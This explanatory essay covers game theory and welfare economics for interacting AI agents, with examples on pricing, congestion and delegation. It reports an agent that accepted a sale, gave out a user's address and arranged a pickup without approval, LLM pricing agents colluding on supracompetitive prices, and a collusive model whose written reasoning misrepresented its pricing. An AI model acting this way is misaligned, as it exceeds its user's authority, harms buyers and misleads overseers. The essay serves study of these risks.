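# Equilibria among interacting AI agents: can the outcomes be good for society, and who should evaluate them?

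## What is an equilibrium among AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as purchases or offers, with little step-by-step supervision. The person or organisation it acts for is its user (economists say "principal"). When agents for different users buy, sell and bargain with one another, the best move for each depends on what the others do, and their behaviour can settle into a stable pattern that nobody chose. Game theorists, who study such interdependent choices mathematically, call this pattern an equilibrium. Even people who never use an agent have reason to care whether the outcomes can be good for society and who should evaluate them.

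Agents already shop for people, though on a small scale. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI launched a wallet for purchases that ChatGPT makes through retailers' own checkouts, while Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its retail site. It also cites a forecast by the research firm eMarketer that agents will handle about $1.44 billion of American online retail sales from start to finish in 2026. In a survey by the software company Okta, only 31% of respondents said they were likely to let an agent finish a purchase without reviewing it first.

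*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an everyday case in which two such agents meet. Two people each send an assistant to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One person cares most about the beach, the other about public transport. The assistants can bid against each other, or one can give way in return for a payment, which it may then spend on its user's other errands.

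In game theory, a strategy is an agent's full plan of action, for instance "bid up to 900 euros, and give way for a payment of 50". A payoff is a number that measures how well the result serves the agent's user. A third party is someone who is affected by the agents' dealings but has no agent taking part, such as the family next door to the holiday flat. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on a third party and has no price, such as noise from the guests when nobody pays the family for its lost sleep.

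A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent could raise its payoff by changing only its own strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many agents and options has at least one such equilibrium if agents may choose at random among their options.

### Two sellers and a price

Suppose two firms sell the same product online and each leaves its price to an agent. Both agents choose at the same moment, once, between a high price and a low one. With made-up numbers, the results look like this:

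| Agent A | Agent B | Profit of A | Profit of B | Buyers' gain | Sellers together | Sellers and buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| High | Low | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Low | High | 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Low | Low | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

A row is an equilibrium if neither agent would earn more by changing only its own price. When both prices are high, an agent that cuts its price raises its profit from 3 to 5, so high/high is not an equilibrium. When one price is high and the other low, the high-priced agent earns nothing and could earn 2 by cutting, so that is not an equilibrium either. When both are low, an agent that raised its price would see its profit fall from 2 to 0, so low/low is the only equilibrium in the table. Randomising between prices adds no others, because the low price earns more whatever the other agent does (5 against 3 if the other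 price is high, 2 against 0 if it is low).

The sellers earn 4 between them when they could have earned 6. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Moving from low/low to high/high is one if only the two sellers count. *An Application of Evolutionary Game Theory to Social Dilemmas* uses the term social dilemma for any game with an equilibrium that leaves all the players worse off than some other outcome would. The sellers' game has the same structure as the best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each gain by betraying the other but both end up worse off than if they had kept silent.

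The buyers have no agent in the pricing game, so they are third parties to it. Low prices are worth 6 to them, and high prices are worth 2. With the buyers included, the total payoff is 10 at low/low and 8 at high/high. Moving from low to high prices is then no longer a Pareto improvement, because the buyers lose 4. Moving from high to low prices is not one either, because each seller loses 1. Preferring low/low therefore requires weighing the buyers' gains against the sellers' losses, and adding them up is only one of several ways to do that.

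The ranking can flip again if we count other people. Suppose low prices lead to more sales and more delivery vans, whose noise and fumes do 3 worth of harm to the residents of one street, while high prices bring too few vans to notice. Low/low is then worth 7 in total and high/high is still worth 8, so high/high ranks higher. The agents behave the same way in both rankings, so which outcome is "good" depends on who is counted.

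Calling an outcome an equilibrium means predicting that agents who reach it will stay there, which doesn't imply that the outcome is good. The check for an equilibrium used only the two columns of sellers' profits, so low/low would remain the only equilibrium whatever the buyers' column contained, even a ruinous loss. Competition happens to serve the buyers in this example because of the numbers in the table and because the agents meet only once. Sellers who meet every day can punish a price cut the next day.

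### Several equilibria, and agents that never reach one

Many games have more than one equilibrium, and then knowing everyone's payoffs is not enough to predict the outcome. Suppose two agents, each acting for a user, must use the same payment system to trade. If both use system X, each user gains 3; if both use system Y, each gains 1; if they differ, the deal fails and both get 0. Both using X is an equilibrium, and so is both using Y, because an agent that switched alone would lose the deal. In a third equilibrium, each agent picks X at random a quarter of the time and Y otherwise, and each user gains 0.75 on average, less than in either of the other two. A market could stay on Y for years because it started there, even though both users would prefer X.

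Such games can be harder for current AI systems than the prisoner's dilemma. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite experiments in which large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and most current agents, cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but not in the Battle of the Sexes. In that game, two players want to go to the same place, but each prefers a different one, so there are two good equilibria and the players disagree about which one they want.

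Agents may also never reach an equilibrium. For example, an established shop might do best when it matches a newcomer's price, while the newcomer does best when it charges something different. If each chooses its best reply to the other's last price, the newcomer changes its price, the shop matches it, the newcomer changes back, and the cycle repeats forever. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1964 that even players who choose the best reply to the whole record of past play fail to reach equilibrium in some games. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) treats such cycles as a general feature of learning and gives methods for finding the stable ones.

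Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, constructed a game with three choices per player in which no learning process of a very broad class converges to the equilibria from every starting point. Their game is a rare type with a continuous ring of equilibria, and the result does not cover learning rules that involve chance. For ordinary games, they describe a process that does converge, which picks one equilibrium and moves straight toward it. But somebody must first compute that equilibrium, which is widely believed to be infeasible in large games. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that after seven decades of research nobody knows a learning rule that is both quick to compute at each step and certain to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. They conjecture that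 none exists unless a whole class of problems thought to be hard turns out to be easy.

These problems don't arise in the example of the two sellers, whose agents will find the low price as soon as they try it. Agents can also learn to reach an equilibrium in some broad families of games, including two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. But in a large market with many products and agents, the agents may never reach the equilibrium that the analysis describes, and an evaluator would do better to look at how prices change over time.

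For agents built on language models, the instructions matter a great deal. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each agent's share was its bid divided by the sum of all bids, and each paid what it had bid. The results differed with the prompt:

- When the prompt asked for the highest payoff in the current round only, play converged to the Nash equilibrium.
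- When it asked for the highest total over many rounds, the agents changed their bids slowly, and where they ended up depended on their first, random moves.
- When it left out how long the game would last, play was unstable and varied with the model.
- When it explained that everyone gains if all bids fall together, and advised punishing anyone who took advantage, two agents moved away from the equilibrium to much lower bids.

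That last result is less surprising than it may sound, because the prompt nearly gave the agents the answer. When two users value the capacity equally, each bids 0.5 at equilibrium and gets a payoff of 0.5. If each bids 0.1 instead, each gets 0.9. They still split the capacity equally, so the extra 0.4 each is money that the network operator no longer receives. Yao and colleagues count this as a gain in social welfare because their total includes only the bidders.

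*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that reasoning agents will eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium in an endlessly repeated game if they infer their opponents' strategies from past play and respond well to what they infer. This theoretical result conflicts less than it seems to with the findings of Yao and colleagues, because they compared their agents' bids with the equilibrium of a single round, while an equilibrium of a repeated game can include cooperation that the agents sustain by threats.

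### How this differs from a market of people

All the definitions so far fit human traders equally well, but AI agents differ partly in their speed. They can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so a person often cannot step in while a bad pattern is forming. Tomašev and colleagues expect "high-frequency negotiation" between personal assistants, by analogy with high-frequency trading on stock exchanges, and cite the 2010 flash crash as a warning. Hadfield and Koh put the losses in that crash at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and judge that trading algorithms probably made it worse.

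Many agents may also be copies of one model. Hadfield and Koh note that copies tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, so their errors do not cancel out as those of independent people might. Copies can change the equilibrium too. In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) model AI providers that each advise a large population of clients and try to maximise those clients' total payoff. They prove that, in a single round, shared advice can create new equilibria only if some provider advises clients on more than one side of the same encounter. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which players lose 2 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 5 and the defector loses nothing. One provider advises 90% of the clients and another advises 10%. The large provider's clients mostly meet each other, so it tells them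 to cooperate. The small provider tells its clients to defect, and they benefit from the others' cooperation. The large provider's clients lose 2.3 on average and the small provider's lose 0.4, both less than the 4 they would lose if everyone defected.

By the same reasoning, a single provider that advised both sellers and maximised their joint profit would choose high/high, which gives them 6 in total rather than 5 or 4. This cooperation between copies would leave the buyers 4 worse off. Shaki and colleagues present their model as forward-looking, and say that developers today typically optimise systems for the individual user.

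The equilibrium also depends on the agents' preferences, which a designer sets. A firm can choose an AI agent's objective, but it cannot choose what a human sales manager cares about. Hadfield and Koh describe a "preference selection game" in which users first choose their agents' goals and the agents then bargain. Small choices at that first stage can decide the outcome. Suppose each pricing agent's objective is its own seller's profit plus some fraction of the other seller's. If the fraction is below two thirds, low/low remains the only equilibrium. Above two thirds, high/high becomes the only equilibrium, because an agent there scores more than 5 by keeping its price high and only 5 by cutting it. The buyers then lose 4, although both agents do what their designers specified.

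Designers do not fully control this either. Hadfield and Koh stress that training leaves an agent's actual goals opaque, so the payoffs a user has in mind may not be the ones that drive the agent. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reports a small example, based on one user's account and screenshots. He had listed a keyboard for 15 Canadian dollars, and he says Meta's Muse accepted a low offer, gave out his address and arranged a pickup he had never approved. The buyer waited outside for about twenty minutes and left him a bad rating.

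## If every agent serves its own user well, is the result good for everyone?

The man with the keyboard had an agent that failed him. If developers fixed such failures and every agent did exactly what its user wanted, the result would be good for everyone who trades, according to a precise argument from economics. The argument depends on several conditions, and agents meet some of them better than people do and others worse.

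### The case for markets of agents

The argument rests on two theorems that Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in the early 1950s. Both concern a competitive equilibrium, a set of prices at which all traders buy and sell what suits them best and the supply of every good equals the demand. Traders in this model respond only to prices, not to one another's strategies as players in a game do.

The first welfare theorem states that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose dividing the same goods differently would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann would have bought her new bundle if she could have afforded it, so it must cost more than her old one. Nobody else's new bundle can cost less than their old one, or they could have bought it and had money left for something extra. The new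 bundles together must therefore cost more than the old ones, which is impossible because they contain the same goods at the same prices.

An economy in which one person owns nearly everything can also be Pareto efficient. The second welfare theorem states that any Pareto efficient outcome can arise as a competitive equilibrium if somebody first redistributes what people own. A society that wants a fairer outcome could therefore redistribute and leave the rest to the market.

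The theorems hold under these conditions:

- No buyer or seller is large enough to move prices.
- Everything that people care about has a market and a price, so there are no externalities.
- Traders know what they are buying and selling.
- Traders choose what serves them best, and always want a little more of something.
- For the second theorem, large-scale production has no cost advantage, people prefer mixtures of goods to extremes, and redistribution doesn't change how anyone works or trades.

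The theorems also leave out transaction costs, which are the time and money people spend finding a seller, learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps its word. Agents could do all of this very cheaply. Hadfield and Koh expect them to reduce these costs substantially, which would bring markets closer to the conditions the theorems assume. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) makes this case at length. Its title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the costs of using markets shape how firms and industries organise themselves.

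Agents that serve their users well could bring several gains. An agent can compare thousands of flats, while a person can view only a few. Phone companies profit from the many people who choose contracts that don't suit their usage, and an agent that calculates correctly would end that profit. Agents should also be harder to sway with uninformative advertising. Shahidi and colleagues expect producers to respond by investing in what people want rather than in what marketing can persuade them to buy. Agents can also bargain with many sellers at once and for longer, for instance by starting to negotiate a summer 2027 rental in January 2026. They also make some errands worthwhile that people used to skip.

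The same paper gives reasons for caution. Many economists predicted that the internet would make prices for the same product converge, but they largely did not. When products differ, easier search can raise prices. Agents might strengthen this effect, because a buyer whose agent has found a close match has less reason to switch to a cheaper alternative. Firms may also make their prices harder to compare. Greater efficiency need not benefit buyers either. If a firm learned the most each buyer would pay and charged exactly that, every worthwhile sale would still happen, but the buyers would gain nothing. Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

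### When agents' mistakes cancel out

No agent will know perfectly what its user wants. Hadfield and Koh point out that, as a result, the user may get the wrong goods, and prices may stop reflecting what people want. The second harm does not arise if markets are large and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

Independence matters because independent errors mostly cancel. Suppose 10,000 agents buy coffee, and each randomly buys one packet too many or one too few. Total demand is typically off by about 100 packets, the square root of 10,000, although each user still gets the wrong number. If the agents are copies of one model and all buy one packet too many, demand is off by 10,000. The price then rises for everyone, including people who do their own shopping, and producers make more coffee than anyone wants.

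Agents that don't share a model can still be biased, because other parties can profit from biasing them. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent supplied by a shopping platform may steer its user toward the options the platform prefers, and that businesses have already begun writing web content to influence language models.

Agents' systematic errors can also help buyers. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Dai and Koh (2024) in which such errors change the demand that sellers face and so lower the price. Consumers can be better off overall, even after counting the harm from the errors. In a made-up example, a single seller offers a download that costs nothing to copy. Seventy buyers value it at 10 euros and thirty at 6. The seller would earn 700 at a price of 10 and 600 at a price of 6, so it charges 10 and the buyers gain nothing. If twenty of the seventy have overcautious agents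 that refuse to pay more than 6, a price of 10 would bring in only 500, so the seller charges 6 and earns 600. The seventy gain 4 each, or 280 in total. The combined gain of buyers and seller rises from 700 to 880.

This result is compatible with the welfare theorems, because a single seller already violates their condition that nobody can move prices. Once one condition fails, violating another can improve the outcome, which economists call the theory of the second best. In a market where competition has pushed prices down to costs, the same overcautious agents would only miss purchases that their users wanted. So we shouldn't assume that more accurate agents always help buyers, but the finding doesn't justify building inaccurate ones.

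Errors look worse in matching markets, such as dating and hiring, where people also have to choose each other. In a model by Liang (2025), which Hadfield and Koh also summarise, each person has an AI "clone" that represents them with small errors and searches an unlimited population of other people's clones for the best partner. When enough traits matter, people do better by meeting just two others and choosing between them than by relying on the clone's search.

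How much Liang's result matters depends on the decision. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house, where the owner mostly cares about price and speed, with buying one, where location, schools, light, layout and dozens of other things count. The result matters far more for the buyer. A buyer could limit the damage from the agent's errors by having it draw up a shortlist and then visiting those houses.

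### Two roads

Even agents that make no mistakes can produce a bad result if their choices make others worse off. The economist Arthur Pigou described the problem in 1920 using two roads. In a modern version, 1,000 drivers travel from a suburb to the city every morning. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 60 minutes if all 1,000 use it and proportionally less if fewer do.

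| Drivers on the narrow road | Minutes on the narrow road | Minutes on the wide road | Total hours for all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 60 | 1,000 |
| 700 | 42 | 60 | 790 |
| 500 | 30 | 60 | 750 |

If x drivers take the narrow road, the total travel time is (1,000 − x) + x²/1,000 hours, which is lowest at x = 500. But an even split is not an equilibrium, because anyone on the wide road could save almost half an hour by switching. Drivers keep switching until the narrow road is no faster. When all 1,000 are on it, nobody can gain by leaving.

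The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Here it is 1,000/750, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that it never exceeds 4/3 on any road network if travel times rise linearly with traffic. The ratio can be much higher when roads jam suddenly. If the time on the narrow road rises with the tenth power of traffic, the best arrangement puts about 787 drivers on that road, and each takes about five and a half minutes. The total travel time is then about 285 hours, compared with 1,000 in equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5.

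The equilibrium with all 1,000 drivers on the narrow road is not even Pareto efficient. Moving 500 of them to the wide road would halve the journey time for those who stay and leave it unchanged for those who move. The first welfare theorem does not apply because space on the narrow road has no price, so drivers do not pay for the delay they cause. Each driver there slows each of the other 999 by 3.6 seconds, or about an hour in total.

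Better agents can make this worse. Suppose that 300 drivers used to take the wide road out of habit, and all 1,000 drivers together spent 790 hours travelling. Then everyone gets a navigation agent that always finds the fastest route. The 300 switch to the narrow road and save a little time at first, but once they have all switched, it takes 60 minutes too. They still travel for an hour, and the other 700 now take 60 minutes instead of 42, so no user is better off even though every agent found the fastest route.

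Job applications may follow the same pattern. Shahidi and colleagues note that agents make it easy to send an employer a tailored letter. Each applicant benefits from sending more of them, but employers then have to sort through many more applications and find it harder to pick the right candidate.

### Why serving each user is not enough

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) offers a general way to separate failures of control from failures of cooperation. In a delegation game, each user hands all decisions to one agent, whose payoffs may differ from the user's. Control fails when an agent doesn't act as its user would want. Cooperation fails when the agents together reach a poor outcome, even if each serves its own user. Either failure can come from the agents' preferences (which the paper calls alignment) or their competence (capability).

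This gives four possible failures, and the paper defines a score between 0 and 1 for each:

| Score | How to calculate it | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | Put the agent's and the user's payoffs on a common scale and take the distance between them | Same preferences | Opposite preferences |
| Individual capability | Compare the agent's payoff with the best and worst it could have got, given what the others do | Best possible reply | Worst possible reply |
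| Collective alignment | Take the distance between each agent's payoffs and the group's total, with more weight for agents that have more at stake | All agents have the same preferences | The agents' gains and losses cancel out |
| Collective capability | See how far the agents get from the worst equilibrium toward the highest total payoff | Highest total | No better than the worst equilibrium |

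In the paper's example, two self-driving cars can each take the autobahn, worth 6, or a beach road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beach road. Suppose each car's payoffs exactly match its passengers' preferences. The autobahn is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If one took the beach road, their total would be 8 instead of 6, and by taking turns they could average 4 each. Both cars score 1 for individual alignment and individual capability, but their collective capability is 0.

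Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be almost total even when every agent shares its user's preferences and responds optimally to the others. This can happen with just two agents that have two options each. In one prisoner's dilemma, for example, both agents get 100 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 101 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each agent gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and end up with 1. Each user gets 99 less than if both agents had cooperated, in a game where payoffs range from 0 to 101.

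Giving the agents similar preferences does not solve the problem either. Suppose two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, except that if the numbers differ, whoever named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Their interests are nearly the same, since both do well when both numbers are high. But an agent that expects the other to name 100 does better by naming 99, an agent that expects 99 does better by naming 98, and so on down. The only equilibrium is for both to name 2. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games of this general kind, the loss approaches the whole range of payoffs even as the agents' preferences become almost identical.

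Suppose, finally, that agents serve their users and cooperate perfectly. The paper shows that this guarantees a Pareto efficient outcome for the users, but not the highest total welfare. The agents may give users different weights without anyone intending it. If one agent counts each euro as ten points and another counts it as one point, maximising total points favours the first agent's user.

These proofs describe the worst case, and many games have much better outcomes. The paper also simulates small random games with about ten outcomes each, varying one score at a time and holding the others at 0.9. The users' average payoff rose with every score, and alignment affected it more than capability did.

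They conclude that solving all four problems is in general both necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. However, their measure of a good outcome counts only how well the agents' users do. The two sellers' agents from the previous section would score 1 for collective capability by keeping prices high at the buyers' expense. Better cooperation among agents is good for society only if the people it affects have their own agents taking part or some other protection.

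### Two models in which people get nothing from AI

Two theoretical papers reach much bleaker conclusions about markets with AI. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines use electricity to make both consumer goods and new machines. Each machine's software determines how much of the machine's output goes into new machines, and installs itself on every machine produced. Firms choose only how much electricity a machine gets.

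Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a machine produces 3 units. An efficient machine uses 1 unit to replace itself and leaves 2 for people. A copying error then creates a mutant that makes 1.1 copies of itself instead of 1. If nobody can tell the two kinds apart, the mutants multiply about 117-fold in 50 generations, while the number of efficient machines stays the same. Mutants that copy themselves even faster can then displace the first mutants. The process is stable only once machines make nothing but machines and people consume nothing.

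Prices can stop machines from making too many copies if buyers can read a machine's software perfectly. Buyers will then pay nothing for these mutant machines. The owner of a mutant earns nothing from its copies and cuts its electricity, so the mutants die out. Ely and Szentes show that an efficient equilibrium can be stable in this case.

Their main result concerns the case in between, where buyers see how many machines a seller's machine has made, but with some random error. However small that error is, the only stable equilibrium is the one in which people consume nothing. This is because some mutants differ only slightly from the efficient machine. Halving a mutant's deviation cuts its advantage in copying itself by about half, but cuts the penalty from prices by much more than half, because small deviations are hard to see in a noisy signal. For a small enough deviation, the advantage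 always outweighs the penalty.

The result depends on prices being the only defence. Software companies today can install every copy from a checked original and compare the two bit by bit, which would catch the copying errors in the model. The worry applies better to AI systems that help train other AI systems, an example that Ely and Szentes give, because a slight bias could pass from one system to the next without any copying error to detect. Even then, developers could test the new systems and reject them for reasons other than price. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, argues that natural selection alone does not make AI selfish or dangerous, and that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In the model, nobody controls reproduction, and no government can act when consumption starts to fall. The model also doesn't predict how long the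 collapse would take. The model is better evidence that prices alone may not contain self-copying AI than that such a collapse is likely.

In the other model, people get nothing from AI because they stop buying from it. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, human or artificial, that pass a fixed amount of money among themselves. Each agent spends a fixed share of its money on its own production and the rest on others' products, and cares only about its average payoff in the very long run. Money an agent spends on its own production is available to it again in the next period, but it can recover what it spends on others' products only through sales.

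Suppose that agent A gets a payoff of 1 for each euro it spends on itself and b for each euro it spends on agent B's products, and that B spends all its money on A's products. If A buys only from B, it ends up holding half of all the money, and its long-run payoff is b/2. If A buys only from itself, it ends up with all the money and a payoff of 1. Buying from B is therefore worthwhile only if b is at least 2, and b has to be higher if B spends less on A's products. So trade requires each agent to find the other's products at least twice as good as its own. Even then, no trade is also an equilibrium.

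If two powerful AI agents join the economy and their products give every buyer more per euro than anything people make, the agents have no reason to buy from people. Money that people spend on AI then never comes back, and people who kept buying would eventually run out. Cai and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, people and the AI agents don't trade with each other. This is less alarming than the collapse in Ely and Szentes, because people can still trade among themselves as they did before.

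The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that the payoff per euro never changes. In an ordinary market, people who could not sell their work would lower their prices until some of it was worth buying, even from a less capable producer, though the price could fall too low to live on. Economists since David Ricardo have explained trade between strong and weak economies this way. The second assumption is that the near future has no weight, so a person who could buy a cure today would refuse it if the money never came back. The third is that the AI agents spend their money only among themselves, whereas real AI companies pay staff, suppliers, taxes and shareholders. The model becomes more relevant if the owners of AI come to spend very little on what other people produce.

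Cai and colleagues leave discounting of the future and a growing money supply to later work. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same authors, points out that spending in the earlier model does not depend on how wealth is distributed. It also describes a model by Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) that looks closer to today's economy. In that model, firms save on wages by replacing workers with AI, but the lost jobs reduce what consumers can spend. Competition can push firms to automate more than is good for the economy as a whole, much as drivers crowd onto the narrow road, because each firm keeps its own wage savings while other firms bear most of the lost sales.

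## Do pricing agents settle on prices that harm buyers?

The two sellers' agents chose low prices because they met only once. Real shops set prices repeatedly, and each can see what the other charged the day before. Suppose the same pricing game repeats every day. A seller still earns 3 a day when both prices are high, 2 when both are low, and 5 when it alone charges the low price. Suppose also that each agent charges the high price until either agent charges the low one, and then charges the low price forever.

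Let d be the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent puts on tomorrow's profit compared with today's. An agent that sticks to the high price earns 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). An agent that cuts its price earns 5 today and 2 on every later day, or 5 + 2d/(1 − d) in total. Sticking to the high price therefore pays if

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + 2d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 3d, so d must be at least 2/3. If it is, high prices are an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the buyers gain 2 a day instead of 6. Economists call prices above the competitive level supracompetitive, and they call it tacit collusion when sellers sustain such prices without agreement or communication.

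Sellers who change prices daily easily meet the minimum of 2/3, because at an interest rate of 5% a year, a euro tomorrow is worth about 0.9999 euros today. A bigger obstacle to collusion is that a rival may not notice a price cut. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) derive a condition for this case in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. With the profits above, d must be at least 2/(2 + r), where r is the probability that the rival notices a cut. The minimum is 0.8 if the rival notices half of all cuts and 0.95 if it notices one in ten. Agents that read every competitor's price all day largely remove this obstacle.

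Low prices every day are also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are. Researchers have to run pricing agents, or look at markets that use them, to learn which prices the agents arrive at.

### From trial and error to language models

Calvano and colleagues (2020) produced the best-known evidence that software can arrive at high prices by itself. Their sellers used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. For each pair of prices the sellers could have charged in the last round, a Q-learning agent estimates the long-run profit from each price it could charge next. After each round, it moves the estimate for the price it charged toward the profit it earned plus its discounted estimate for the best price in the next round. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, less often over time. Two such agents learned to charge prices above the competitive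 level. When one cut its price, the other cut too, and both then returned to the high price over several rounds.

Most later studies use the same simulated market. Each product costs 1 to make. A seller that charges p gets a share of the buyers equal to exp((2 − p)/0.25), divided by 1 plus the sum of this term over all sellers. The remaining buyers buy nothing. A lower price attracts many buyers but never all of them. With two sellers, the single-round equilibrium price is 1.47, which researchers treat as the competitive price. A monopolist selling both products would charge 1.92.

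The formula also gives the harm to buyers. Per 100 potential buyers, moving from the competitive to the monopoly price raises the sellers' joint profit by about 23 and costs the buyers about 39. Nobody gains the other 16, because 27 of the 100 buy nothing at the monopoly price, compared with 6 at the competitive price.

Q-learning is slow. When Keppo and colleagues trained sellers with it, they counted the learning as finished only after each agent's preferred reply to every pair of prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. If sellers set one price a day, those rounds alone would take more than 270 years.

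Evidence from real markets is rarer. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, margins rose after both had adopted it, but not when only one had. Better demand forecasting alone would probably have raised a single adopter's margins too. But the stations chose whether and when to adopt, so other changes in the local market could have contributed to the rise.

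Language models can set prices without long training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 into Calvano's market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 past rounds of both sellers' prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers prompted each agent to seek the highest long-run profit, without mentioning collusion, revealing the demand formula or saying that the competitor was a machine.

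The experiment compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other encouraged "risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and added that undercutting the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. With the second prompt, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69. The first prompt led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents with the first prompt also said that lower prices sell more, so the wording seems to have changed what they focused on rather than what they knew. A shopkeeper choosing between the two prompts would have little reason to expect different prices.

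The latest version of the paper adds 21 runs from February 2026 that used GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. Each seller earned 27.2 per 100 potential buyers, compared with 22.3 in competition and 33.8 in a monopoly. Prices also stayed high when demand changed randomly, when products were of unequal quality and when sellers had different prompts.

Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour in auctions where two bidders value an item equally and the winner pays its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to the full value, so low bids harm the seller instead of the buyers. They also cite Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), who found that speculators using Q-learning to trade securities can sustain profits above the competitive level. An American regulator worries that a few sophisticated speculators gain from such trading at other investors' expense.

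### Which agents keep prices high?

Later experiments often found high prices, but not with every model. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) let four sellers compete for 200 rounds, using the cheapest model from each of four providers with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The profit column gives the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers captured.

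| Models running the four sellers | Average price | Profit gap captured | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

The GPT sellers earned less than they would have in competition, yet their buyers paid the highest prices in the table. In most of these runs, prices rose above the monopoly level, where so many buyers leave that sellers' profits fall too. Sellers' profits alone are therefore a poor measure of the harm to buyers.

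Agents can keep prices high even when they explain their pricing accurately. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared nine models in markets with two or three sellers. The model whose written reasoning best matched how it set prices kept prices above the competitive level in both kinds of market. The most collusive model accurately reported that it meant to cooperate, but its reasoning did not match how it arrived at its prices. Lee and Park conclude that reading agents' reasoning is not enough to guard against collusion.

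The same model can also behave very differently depending on how a firm sets it up. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a more competitive market, where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets all the buyers, which should push prices almost down to cost. When the agents saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round, buyers kept only 15% of the total gains from trade. When the agents instead saw a summary of their own results and chose a mix of prices every 25 or 50 rounds, buyers kept 95%.

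Bichler and colleagues altered one feature of Calvano's market at a time to find out which change mattered. Choosing a mix of prices instead of a single price made no difference. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full history with a summary, cut the price increase roughly in half. This fits the role of detection in the repeated game, but hiding prices does not reliably keep prices down. In one run of the harsher market, an agent that could not see its rival's prices learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. The final average price was 0.26, while the competitive range went up to about 0.13 and the ceiling was 0.36.

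Agents' patience also affects prices, at least when the difference in patience is extreme. Keppo and colleagues ran pairs of agents built on a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ten times per condition for up to 1,000 rounds. When both agents were prompted to give the next round a weight of 0.95, they settled at 1.80. When both were prompted to give it no weight, they settled at 1.47, the competitive price. Pairs with one agent of each kind settled at about 1.62. When both agents were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices, they settled at 1.58.

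Fish and colleagues, by contrast, found that telling agents to prefer earlier profits left prices unchanged, at 1.69. The two results are compatible. In Calvano's market, two sellers can sustain the monopoly price if the weight they put on the next round's profits is at least about 0.4, even when a cheater picks the most profitable price cut. A mild preference for early profits leaves that weight well above 0.4.

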